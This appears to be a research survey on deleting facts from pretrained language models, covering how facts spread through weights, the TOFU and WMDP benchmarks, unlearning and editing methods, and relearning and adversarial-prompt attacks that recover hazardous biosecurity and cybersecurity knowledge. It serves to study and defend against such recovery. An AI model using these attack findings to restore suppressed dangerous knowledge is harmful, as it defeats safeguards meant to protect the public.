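# Deleting facts from pretrained language models, and what storing facts in editable rows changes

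## How a fact gets into a model's weights, and what deleting it would mean

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been part of its training. It is hardly worth attempting with a small model, because the developer can remove the data and train again. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on trillions of words, which is too expensive to repeat whenever somebody wants a fact deleted. Training also stores what the model has learned in one large collection of numbers, not in a list of facts that someone could edit. No accepted method can remove a single fact from those numbers and show that it is gone. Some newer designs keep facts apart from the shared numbers, in separate entries that a person can delete one at a time.

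People want facts deleted from models for several reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, lists such laws among the main reasons the field exists. Copyright is another reason, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Safety researchers want models that lack knowledge useful for building weapons. These requests differ in scope, since a privacy complaint may concern a few facts about one person, while a worry about bioweapons covers much of virology, most of which doctors need.

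### From a sentence to the weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It computes these probabilities using its weights (also called parameters), often billions of numbers that stay the same whatever the input. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the longest phase of training, a program feeds the model text from the web and elsewhere, compares its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The procedure treats a birthplace, a line of computer code and a false rumour alike, as tokens to predict, and marks none of them as a fact.

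Take an invented woman and an invented sentence: "Ana Ruiz was born in Cádiz." When the training program reaches the word "in", the model gives "Cádiz" a low probability, and an error signal travels back through the network. For any one matrix of weights W that turns an input vector x into an output Wx, plain gradient descent makes this change:

W_new = W_old − η · e · xᵀ

Here η is a small step size and e is the error signal that reaches the matrix. The product e · xᵀ is a matrix the same size as W, so the update changes every entry of W except those where the corresponding entry of e or x is zero. Ana's birthplace is therefore stored as small changes across the network rather than in one location, and training on the next sentence, about football or tax law, changes the same weights again.

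The finished matrix is its random starting value plus the sum of all the updates, with one such product for every token in the training text. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this equivalence to write any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a function of its training examples. Developers could not delete Ana's birthplace just by subtracting her term from this sum. They do not keep the terms, and even a complete record would not be enough. The error at each step depends on all the weights at that moment, so Ana's sentence slightly changed every later update. Subtracting her term would leave those later updates in place, even though they were computed from weights that included it.

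Now put the same fact in a table.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | place of birth | Cádiz |
| Ana Ruiz | occupation | translator |
| Tomás Vega | place of birth | Lugo |

Each line is a row, a separately addressed entry in a store of facts. Deleting the first row removes Ana's birthplace and leaves the rows for her occupation and for Tomás Vega unchanged, which anyone can confirm by inspecting the table. A language model could read such a table whenever it needs a fact, but it would still need ordinary weights to understand the question and phrase the answer. Those weights, which every input passes through, form the model's backbone. The backbone may also have absorbed the deleted fact, and inspecting the table cannot show whether it has.

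### Where in the network the fact sits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each refine a vector for every token. A layer adds two contributions to that vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector by itself. The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way of reading them that much later work has adopted. Leaving out some constants, the layer computes

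FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the token's vector, K and V are weight matrices and f turns negative numbers into zero. The matrix K consists of many key vectors. The better x matches a key, the larger the coefficient that results, and that coefficient scales the corresponding value vector in V. The layer's output is the sum of the scaled values.

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and had graduate students read the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a particular last word, while those in the higher layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

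The other results are evidence against treating a layer as a table with an entry for Ana Ruiz. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 key-value pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value that went into it, so it came from the combination of values. Five years later, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the lookup as "one interpretation" of these layers.

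The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many weights change when a model trains on a sentence. Plain gradient descent leaves inactive pairs unchanged and updates all 1,024 numbers in the key and all 1,024 in the value of each active pair. If 10% to 50% of pairs are active across the 16 layers, training on a single predicted token changes about 13 to 67 million of the roughly 134 million feed-forward weights in this model, which is small by present standards. Most of those weights change by a minute amount.

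Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to narrow the search for where a model stores a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs one prompt through the model three times. In the first run, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every internal state. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which damages the prediction. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one recorded state, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of Seattle's probability returns. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 points. At that same token,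 restoring feed-forward contributions recovered at most 6.6 points, while restoring attention contributions recovered at most 1.6.

We would therefore look for the fact about Ana in the middle feed-forward layers at the token "Ruiz". Meng and colleagues hypothesized that recall happens there, and supported this by changing one feed-forward matrix to rewrite single facts. The hypothesis seems sound as an account of where recall happens, but it has been a poor guide to where a fact can be changed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared tracing results with the success of edits and found that tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance in edit success once the choice of layer was taken into account.

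Other work measures how much knowledge a model can store rather than where it is stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of people much like Ana, with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer drawn at random. They trained models from scratch on these texts alone and calculated the fewest bits of information a model must hold to answer as accurately as it did. Capacity was about 2 bits per parameter when training had presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter at 100 presentations. Their birth cities came from a list of 200, so adding a city to a name the model already stores takes 7.6 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is the capacity of about four parameters, although training doesn't reserve four specific parameters for the city.

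Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models without feed-forward layers. These models came close to the same 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations of each fact, so attention weights can evidently hold facts when there are no feed-forward layers to hold them. Rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, from which they infer that knowledge must be stored very compactly across all layers. If they are right, there is little reason to expect unused space around a fact that someone wants to delete.

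The often-cited figure of 2 bits per parameter is not fully settled. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random strings in *How much do language models memorize?* and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) therefore gives a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in a similar test with random labels. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute the linear relationship itself. With much longer training and tuning, they found that the width a one-layer model needs to memorise a set of random facts grows only with the logarithm of their number, up to 49,920 facts. However, their parameter count excludes the embedding table, which holds a vector for every entity and grows with the number of facts in their set-up. A model cannot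 compress random facts below their information content, so the table presumably stores much of that information, and the result does not overturn a limit on bits per parameter for the model as a whole.

Whatever the constant, a model's capacity is far smaller than its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters (about 32 gigabytes on disk) trained on 15 trillion tokens (about 7 terabytes). In their experiments, models memorised individual examples until capacity ran out, and then general patterns began to displace the details. In a model of ordinary size, Ana's birthplace therefore competes for weights with patterns from millions of other sentences, including patterns about Spanish names and towns.

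### What would count as deleting it

Suppose Ana asks the developer to delete her birthplace. Researchers call the data whose influence should go the forget set, and the data whose influence should stay the retain set. The standard of success is a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Ren and colleagues express the task as a minimisation,

p_u = arg min D(p, p*)

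where p* is the distribution of answers that the retrained reference gives, D is some measure of distance between distributions, and p ranges over the distributions that an unlearning method can reach. The aim is to come as close to the reference as possible on every input, including all those that have nothing to do with Ana.

Perfect unlearning therefore means giving "Cádiz" the same probability as a reference model that never read about Ana Ruiz, and that probability need not be zero. The reference model could still guess from her name that she is Spanish and give Cádiz the same modest chance as other Spanish cities. A model that rules out only Cádiz doesn't match the reference, and an attentive questioner could infer that Cádiz was the deleted answer.

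The formula also compares only answers, so a model could answer every ordinary question as the reference would and still contain the birthplace. That would be suppression, where the model stops giving the information but still holds it, rather than removal, where nobody can recover the information from the model any longer. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by which of the two their designers intend, and point out that the need varies. Data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for a filter against harmful answers. But the designers' intention doesn't establish which one a method achieves, and neither do ordinary questions. Telling them apart requires tests such as hostile rewording, inspection of the internal states, or a little further training to see whether the fact returns suspiciously fast.

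It also matters when the model learned the fact. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it for a shorter time on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. If the model learns Ana's birthplace in fine-tuning, the researcher knows exactly which sentences taught it, and little or no later training builds on it. If the model learns it in pretraining, the fact may be scattered, in many phrasings, across documents that nobody has listed. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that one pass through Wikipedia presents the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one pass through a large web crawl a million times. Ana's birthplace would appear far less often, but it may still turn up in an interview, a conference programme and a cousin's blog. Fine-tuned facts seem likely to be easier to delete, so success with them is weak evidence about facts from pretraining.

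### TOFU and its p-value

*TOFU*, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), tests unlearning on facts that a model learned in fine-tuning. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Since no author exists outside the data set, the researcher can easily make a reference model by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on only the remaining authors. Each test tries to remove everything about a person. Maini and colleagues leave aside what they call instance-level unlearning, which removes one answer about someone and keeps their other details.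 Deleting a single row does this, and it is what Ana asked for.

Scoring starts from a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author. If Ana were one of them, the question might be where she was born. The evaluator takes a reworded true answer ("Ana Ruiz's birthplace is Cádiz") and several false ones of the same form ("Ana Ruiz's birthplace is Bilbao"), and computes

truth ratio = average probability of the false answers ÷ probability of the reworded true answer

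with every probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A ratio near zero shows a strong preference for the truth. Rewording matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence from the training set, and a model might lose that sentence while still favouring its content.

The evaluator then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between their cumulative distributions. The benchmark's forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that wide if both models' ratios came from the same distribution. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 means the unlearned model is distinguishable from one that never saw the forgotten authors. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues first tried scored above 0.05 on the 1% forget set, and on the larger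 sets the models that scored well had become unusable.

A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a difference. A difference may still exist, and the value does not mean there is a 95% chance that the facts are gone. The test's sensitivity depends heavily on the number of questions. With two forgotten authors there are 40 questions, and by the standard approximation the widest gap must reach about 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, before p drops below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a gap of about 0.10 is enough, so the same passing score is weaker evidence on the smaller set.

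The test also measures only the probabilities of a few prepared answers to plainly worded questions. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated several methods with forget quality above 0.91 and could still extract the supposedly forgotten information with adversarial prompts. Forget quality measures how closely a model resembles the reference on plainly worded questions, so a model can score high by suppressing the information without deleting it.

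TOFU has a second score, model utility, for damage to what the model should still know. It is the harmonic mean of nine measurements taken on the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world, so one very low result pulls the whole score down.

### WMDP

The other common benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), tests knowledge from pretraining. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which specialists wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Before any unlearning, the open model Zephyr-7B correctly answered 65.5% of the biology questions and 42.9% of the cybersecurity questions.

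The name includes the word "proxy" because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself be dangerous. The questions instead cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and the compilers removed any that their experts flagged as sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private check. The models they tested had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent support for the proxy, at least in biology.

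Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge a malicious user would need, but that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the pieces into a working plan. A low score is harder to interpret after unlearning. A model that knows nothing scores 25%, but a model also scores about 25% if unlearning has only disrupted how it handles biology questions and the knowledge is still somewhere in the weights.

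In this benchmark, the forget set contains documents related to the test questions but not the questions themselves. The documents are research papers for biology and material from the code-hosting site GitHub for cybersecurity. The retain set is usually Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses this setup, applies its method directly to pretrained models, and checks for collateral damage with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Unlike TOFU, the benchmark uses real facts, and its setting is closer to what a developer would face. But forget quality can't be measured as it is in TOFU, because that requires comparison with a model that never saw the material. Nobody has a Zephyr-7B pretrained without the hazardous material, or can list every document from which the existing one learned it.

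## The view that facts can be removed from trained weights

The first argument for removing facts from existing weights is that no developer can train a new reference model for every deletion request. Requests keep arriving one at a time, while changing a finished model can be quick. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method takes about two minutes per deletion on a model with 1 billion parameters, compared with tens of minutes for the iterative methods it was tested against.

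Advocates also point out that a fact leaves traces in the weights, and that Meng and colleagues could rewrite a fact by changing a single matrix. If researchers can rewrite a fact in place, they can presumably erase it too. Removal methods have also improved. Early ones often ruined the model, or hid facts that came back after a little more training. The strongest evidence for this view is that, on some tests, a determined attacker does little better than guessing against the best combinations of methods from 2026.

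### Running the training backwards

Ordinary training raises the probability of the text the model reads. Gradient ascent lowers it for the forget set, by minimising

L_GA = average of log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the answer y after the prompt x. For Ana Ruiz, x is "Ana Ruiz was born in" and y is "Cádiz".

The problem with this loss is that it has no lower bound. As the probability p of "Cádiz" approaches zero, log p falls towards minus infinity. The gradient of log p with respect to the model's raw score for "Cádiz" is 1 − p, which is 0.1 when the model is 90% sure of the answer and 0.999 when it gives the answer one chance in a thousand. Gradient ascent therefore pushes weakly while the model still knows the fact and at almost full strength once the answer has gone, changing weights that the model also uses for every other sentence.

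Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, tried to remove 40 real-world facts, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, from the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The model's score, measured as the share of the correct answer's words it produced, was 0.82 before unlearning. After gradient ascent, it was 0.00 on both the facts to be forgotten and the facts the model was meant to keep. The same method did far less harm when the facts came from fine-tuning. It cut the score on 20 invented facts about contracts from 1.00 to 0.16 and left a score of 0.69 on the rest. The forget sets differ in size, which makes the comparison imperfect, but the results are consistent with the expectation that pretrained facts are harder to remove.

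The usual remedy is a second term that rewards good behaviour on the retain set:

L = L_GA + λ · L_retain

The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. L_retain can be the ordinary training loss on retained text, in which case the method is called gradient difference. It can also be a penalty for moving the model's predictions on that text away from the original ones. On the 40 real facts, gradient difference reached 0.30 on the forgotten set and 0.62 on the retained set. The penalty version still destroyed the model, scoring zero on both sets. The two terms often pull the same weights in opposite directions, and one proposal that Ren and colleagues describe scales the two gradients to equal length before combining them, so that neither dominates.

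Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forgetting term itself:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))

Here π_ref is the model before unlearning, σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting. This loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight,

w = 2σ(β · log(π / π_ref))

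and this weight acts as a brake. At the start π equals π_ref, so w is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. With β = 1, the weight has dropped to 0.18 by the time the probability of "Cádiz" is a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. A smaller β delays the brake: with β = 0.1 the weight at a hundredth is still 0.77. Ren and colleagues report a proof that NPO diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

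A model can still lose a good deal of accuracy before the bound on NPO's loss takes effect. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran NPO and gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B with the biology questions from WMDP. NPO lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 51.9%, and gradient ascent lowered it to 56.1%. They stopped each method at its own threshold, so these figures don't show that NPO is the more harmful of the two.

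### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which came out of the same paper as WMDP, ignores the model's answers and works on its internal states:

L_RMU = average over forget-set texts of Σ_t ‖h(t) − c · u‖²

The vector h(t) is the model's internal state for token t at a chosen layer, u is a random direction, and c is the target distance along u. Training pushes the states for text about viruses towards c · u, which carries no useful information for the later layers. A second loss term penalises changes to the states for retained text. When the model is then asked a biology question, the later layers receive something close to noise, so its answer is a guess.

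In Xiao and colleagues' runs, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 64.0% to 26.7%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.1% to 45.5%. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove knowledge, and RMU as one intended to suppress it. That seems right, because the RMU loss only trains the model to stop producing usable states from text about biology, which doesn't require the weights to lose the biology. Anyone defending the view that facts can be removed therefore needs evidence from other methods.

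### Rewriting one association

Locate-and-edit methods come closest to what Ana asked for. They treat one feed-forward layer as a memory, find what it stores for a given subject, and change that with a formula, which avoids the risk of a long training run going wrong. The best known is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues used.

When the model reads "Ruiz", the layer first computes a vector of coefficients, k, and the value matrix W then turns it into an output Wk. Suppose the editor wants the output v* instead. ROME computes

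W_new = W + (v* − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C records how strongly, and in what combinations, the coefficients are active in ordinary text. Of all the matrices that give exactly v* for Ana, this one changes the outputs for ordinary text least, in the sense of total squared error. The change is a single column multiplied by a single row, which is what "rank-one" means. A gradient step on one token has the same form, so the edit resembles one very well-aimed training step.

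A toy layer with three coefficients and two outputs shows what happens. Let the first output be support for "Cádiz" and the second support for "translator", which is Ana's occupation. The matrix W has rows (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and Ana's coefficients are k = (1, 2, 0). Her output is then

Wk = (3·1 + 1·2 + 0·0, 0·1 + 1·2 + 1·0) = (5, 2)

The editor wants (0, 2), which removes support for Cádiz and leaves the occupation unchanged, so the gap is (−5, 0). In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix. The denominator is then 1·1 + 2·2 = 5, and the change is (−5, 0) times (1, 2, 0) divided by 5. This subtracts (1, 2, 0) from the first row of W and leaves the second row unchanged. The new first row is (2, −1, 0), so Ana's support for Cádiz is 2·1 − 1·2 = 0.

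Tomás Vega's coefficients have nothing in common with Ana's, while those of Lucía Ruiz, who is also invented and was also born in Cádiz, overlap with Ana's.

| Person | Coefficients | Output before | After the simple edit | After the edit with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | (1, 2, 0) | (5, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Tomás Vega | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Lucía Ruiz | (2, 1, 0) | (7, 1) | (3, 1) | (4.1, 1) |

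Lucía unintentionally loses more than half of her support for Cádiz. The last column shows the effect of C, assuming that the first coefficient's average square in ordinary text is four times as large as that of each of the other two. ROME then puts more of the change on the second coefficient, and Lucía loses less support. She still loses some, as will anyone whose coefficients overlap with Ana's. In a real layer, a typical input activates many pairs at once, so nearly everyone's coefficients overlap with Ana's, though mostly by very little.

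MEMIT extends the formula to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. With the coefficient vectors of all the facts as the columns of a matrix K, and the gaps between wanted and current outputs as the columns of R, the update is

W_new = W + R · Kᵀ · (C + K·Kᵀ)⁻¹

It finds the best compromise between the new targets and the old outputs, so it no longer hits every target exactly. The scale of C sets how much weight the old outputs get.

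Both formulas were made for replacing a fact, so somebody who wants to delete one has to decide what to put in its place. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (2024) adapts the MEMIT approach to deletion in a method called LAW. Another option is to aim for nothing at all. If every target is zero then R = −WK, and the update becomes

W_new = W − W · K·Kᵀ · (C + K·Kᵀ)⁻¹

*AI Engram* uses the same erasure formula, but Kwon and colleagues derive it differently, from four criteria that neuroscientists use for a memory trace. The trace should respond to the remembered thing and to little else, and it should reproduce the internal state that goes with the memory. Adding the trace to a network that lacks the memory should create the memory, and removing it should abolish the memory. When these criteria are written as constraints on a weight matrix, the solution is the formula above, with C computed from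 the text to be kept.

Applying the formula to Ana in the toy layer, again with C as the identity, shrinks her output from (5, 2) to (0.83, 0.33). This weakens both her birthplace and her occupation, because the formula removes whatever the layer returns for her coefficients and can't be limited to one attribute. It therefore suits a request to forget a person better than a request to forget one fact about her.

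Kwon and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.2-1B with TOFU, removing facts about 20 of its fictitious authors. The version that adjusts the strength of the edit to each matrix reached a forget quality of about 0.86, while NPO scored a failing 0.01. It reproduced forgotten answers word for word less often than any of the eight iterative methods they tried, but did worse than several of them on a privacy score, with 0.65 against 0.95 for the best. The model had learned the facts through fine-tuning, and none of these scores tests whether further training would bring them back.

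The same experiments complicate the claim that we know where facts are stored. The traces were largest, relative to the original weights, in the matrices that determine where attention is directed and in a feed-forward gating matrix. Editing only those matrices worked as well as editing all of them. Meng and colleagues, however, had traced recall mainly to feed-forward layers at the subject's name. The two findings may be compatible, since fine-tuned facts could well be stored in different places from pretrained ones, but anyone using a method that relies on location would have to know which locations apply.

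### A refusal as the new fact

The simplest way to make an editing method delete a fact is to give it "I don't know" as the new answer. Li and colleagues did this with five editing methods and compared them with four unlearning methods. They argue that a chat model that has properly unlearned a fact should respond as it does when asked about anything it never learned, which is generally to say that it doesn't know.

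On the 40 real facts in Llama-2-7B, ROME and MEMIT did as badly as gradient ascent, scoring close to zero on both forgotten and retained facts. Each edit shifted the weights slightly, and the combined shift from 40 edits was too large. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that confines the change to directions that retained knowledge does not use, scored 0.08 on the forgotten facts and 0.69 on the retained ones, better on both than gradient difference. WISE, which keeps its edits in a side memory, scored 0.28 and 0.76. Li and colleagues conclude that editing methods are strong baselines, especially for pretrained facts, but the result varies by model. On Mistral-7B, WISE removed almost all the facts it was meant to remove, but its score on the retained facts fell from 0.86 to 0.13.

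They also found a simple fix for ROME and MEMIT. Since many questions can share one refusal, they joined the questions in groups of five and made one edit per group, which reduced 80 edits to 16. On a combined score with a maximum of 2, ROME then reached 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, close to AlphaEdit at 1.64 and slightly above gradient difference at 1.60.

This is weak evidence of removal. Li and colleagues tried to recover the facts only by rewording the questions, which raised the share of the correct answer that the models returned from 0.08 to 0.14 for AlphaEdit and from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE. They did not train the edited models further or look for the old answers in their internal states. A model can learn to refuse a question about Ana without losing the stored answer. WISE keeps the old facts almost by design, since it leaves the original weights unchanged alongside the side memory.

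### Editing the lookup and leaving the read-out

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) suspect that most edits act on the wrong part of the process by which models recall facts. Earlier research divides that process into stages. When a model recalls an athlete's sport, for example, certain feed-forward layers in the middle of the model first add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the vector for the athlete's name. Later components read the sport from that vector and turn it into the next word. The paper argues that causal tracing, which looks for whatever most affects the output, tends to find these later components. Editing them blocks one route to the answer but leaves the fact in the vector, where another route can use it.

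Their main experiment used three models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and 1,567 athletes who each play basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sport from the internal states after each layer. The layers where the probes' accuracy rises steeply are the ones that add the sport. The researchers then fine-tuned only those feed-forward layers, using a loss with three parts that teach a false sport for 16 or 64 chosen athletes, preserve the other athletes' sports, and protect general text. For comparison, they used the same loss on components picked by causal tracing, on random components and on the whole model.

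All the edits change the answer to the question they were trained on, so the informative results come from other questions. When Guo and colleagues asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice form, only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully, and they gave the new answer more often than the others by over 40%. Probes gave similar results. A probe could still read the true sport from the early layers almost every time after edits guided by causal tracing, and did so least often after lookup edits.

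Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the chosen athletes and asked about the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after lookup edits. This is a good partial answer to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They agree with that study about tracing, but show that another way of locating facts does help with editing.

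It is less clear how widely this result applies. The researchers also ran the relearning test on their other tasks, but the results were uninformative. When they had changed a whole sport to golf, every model relearned easily, because learning that half the players play basketball is enough to infer the rest. With facts from CounterFact, a more varied collection, no model relearned anything, whichever components had been edited. The 20% figure therefore comes from one kind of fact with three possible values. Birthplaces would be harder, since a probe can't easily choose among thousands of towns. For CounterFact, the researchers had to find the lookup layers by hand with a different technique that measures how much each layer feeds the read-out. The main experiments also train the model on a falsehood. A model edited to say that a basketball player plays baseball does not match the retrained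 reference, which would have seen neither the true fact nor the false one.

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, choose the place to edit automatically. For each layer they compute how strongly the forgetting loss pulls on its weights, and divide that by how strongly the retain loss does:

score = ‖gradient of the forgetting loss‖ ÷ (‖gradient of the retain loss‖ + ε)

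The small number ε only prevents division by zero. A high score marks a layer where forgetting the text has little effect on everything else the model does. The method updates the highest-scoring layers, leaves the rest frozen, and adds the next-highest layer if the model still repeats too much of the text it is meant to forget.

In Ranjan and colleagues' tests on TOFU's world facts with Llama-3.2-1B, gradient ascent with a retain term reduced memorised text from 5.8 to 4.2 points on a ten-point scale. The new method, which confines gradient ascent to the selected layers, reduced it to 3.0. SURE, an older selective method, reduced it further, to 2.1, but kept less of the knowledge meant to be retained, scoring 2.0 against 2.4 for the new method and 2.9 for the original model. The new method also came closer to a retrained model on privacy leakage, so it offers a better compromise, although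 SURE forgets more. Ranjan and colleagues report that the new method's forgetting holds up better than that of rival methods under adversarial prompts and when weights are rounded to 8 or 4 bits, but they claim no formal guarantee of erasure. These two checks do not test whether the model would relearn the facts with further training.

Guo and colleagues' work gives another reason to be wary of the score, which measures how easily a layer can change the model's output on the forget set. The read-out stage would score well, but editing it seems to leave the fact in the model.

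### Making the change hard to undo

The most direct attempt to prevent relearning is Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), from May 2026. Xiao and colleagues recorded the outputs of the feed-forward layers in Llama-3.1-8B as it processed the forget set, and split them into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the outputs vary along them. A few dominant components carry most of the variation. They seem to encode what many texts share, such as topic and syntax, while the many minor components hold what is particular to each text.

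Every unlearning method they examined mostly changed the dominant components. When they trained the unlearned model further on related text, those were also the components that went back, often by more than 90%. A simplified analysis, which treats the network as linear near its starting point, gives the share of the change along component k that relearning undoes:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

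Here σ² is the variance along that component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If one component has a hundred times the variance of another, then when relearning has undone 99% of the change along the first, it has undone only about 4.5% along the second. MCU therefore removes the dominant components from the internal states before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on the minor ones.

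The forget sets were 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions from WMDP, with short sentences stating the facts, and a collection of dated twentieth-century events. Xiao and colleagues made the model unlearn each full set, retrained it on four-fifths of that set, and measured accuracy on the remaining fifth, which shares as little information as possible with the rest. They report the highest accuracy this attack reached at any point. MCU can be added to RMU or to MLP Breaking, which trains the model so that its feed-forward outputs on the forget set stop resembling the original ones. They also tried two older methods for improving robustness, CIR, which filters the dominant components out of each weight update, and SAM, which trains toward solutions that small changes to the weights don't disturb.

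| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 → 57.0 | 29.0 → 69.0 | 46.1 → 64.0 |
| NPO | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 27.9 → 63.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
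| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The first number in each cell is the percentage accuracy after unlearning, and the second is the accuracy after the attack. Guessing would give about 25% on the WMDP questions. Gradient ascent and NPO appear to work until the attack, which brings accuracy back almost to its original level, or above it in biology. In the last row, by contrast, an attacker who has four-fifths of the biology facts gets the model to 26.4% on the others. That model scores 64.5% on MMLU, against 65.1% for the original.

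Xiao and colleagues attribute this robustness to MCU, but their table only partly supports that. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking alone recovers 1 to 4 points. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, and CIR with SAM does better than CIR with MCU on cybersecurity. The held-out fifth has about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so gaps of two or three points probably mean little. They also chose how many components to remove partly based on accuracy after the attack, which inflates the result somewhat, although the choice made little difference on cybersecurity.

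The evidence for the explanation is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of methods. When the same number of random or middling components were removed instead of the dominant ones, the attack recovered more, about 37% on cybersecurity compared with 31.6%. A stronger attacker, who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to imitate its internal states, reached only 28.7% on cybersecurity when MCU was added to CIR, compared with 35.8% for CIR alone. The advantage of adding MCU mostly carried over to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

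Even so, their theory predicts only that relearning undoes changes along minor components slowly, at a rate proportional to the components' variance, and a fact that returns slowly is still in the weights. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the attacker's training signal along those components averages out to almost nothing, so no amount of related text would restore them. If that is right, the difference between slow return and no return hardly matters to an attacker who has only related text, but the argument has so far rested on the same linear approximation. They did not test adversarial prompts or the rounding of weights, both of which can bring back facts without retraining.

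## The view that only a model never taught a fact lacks it

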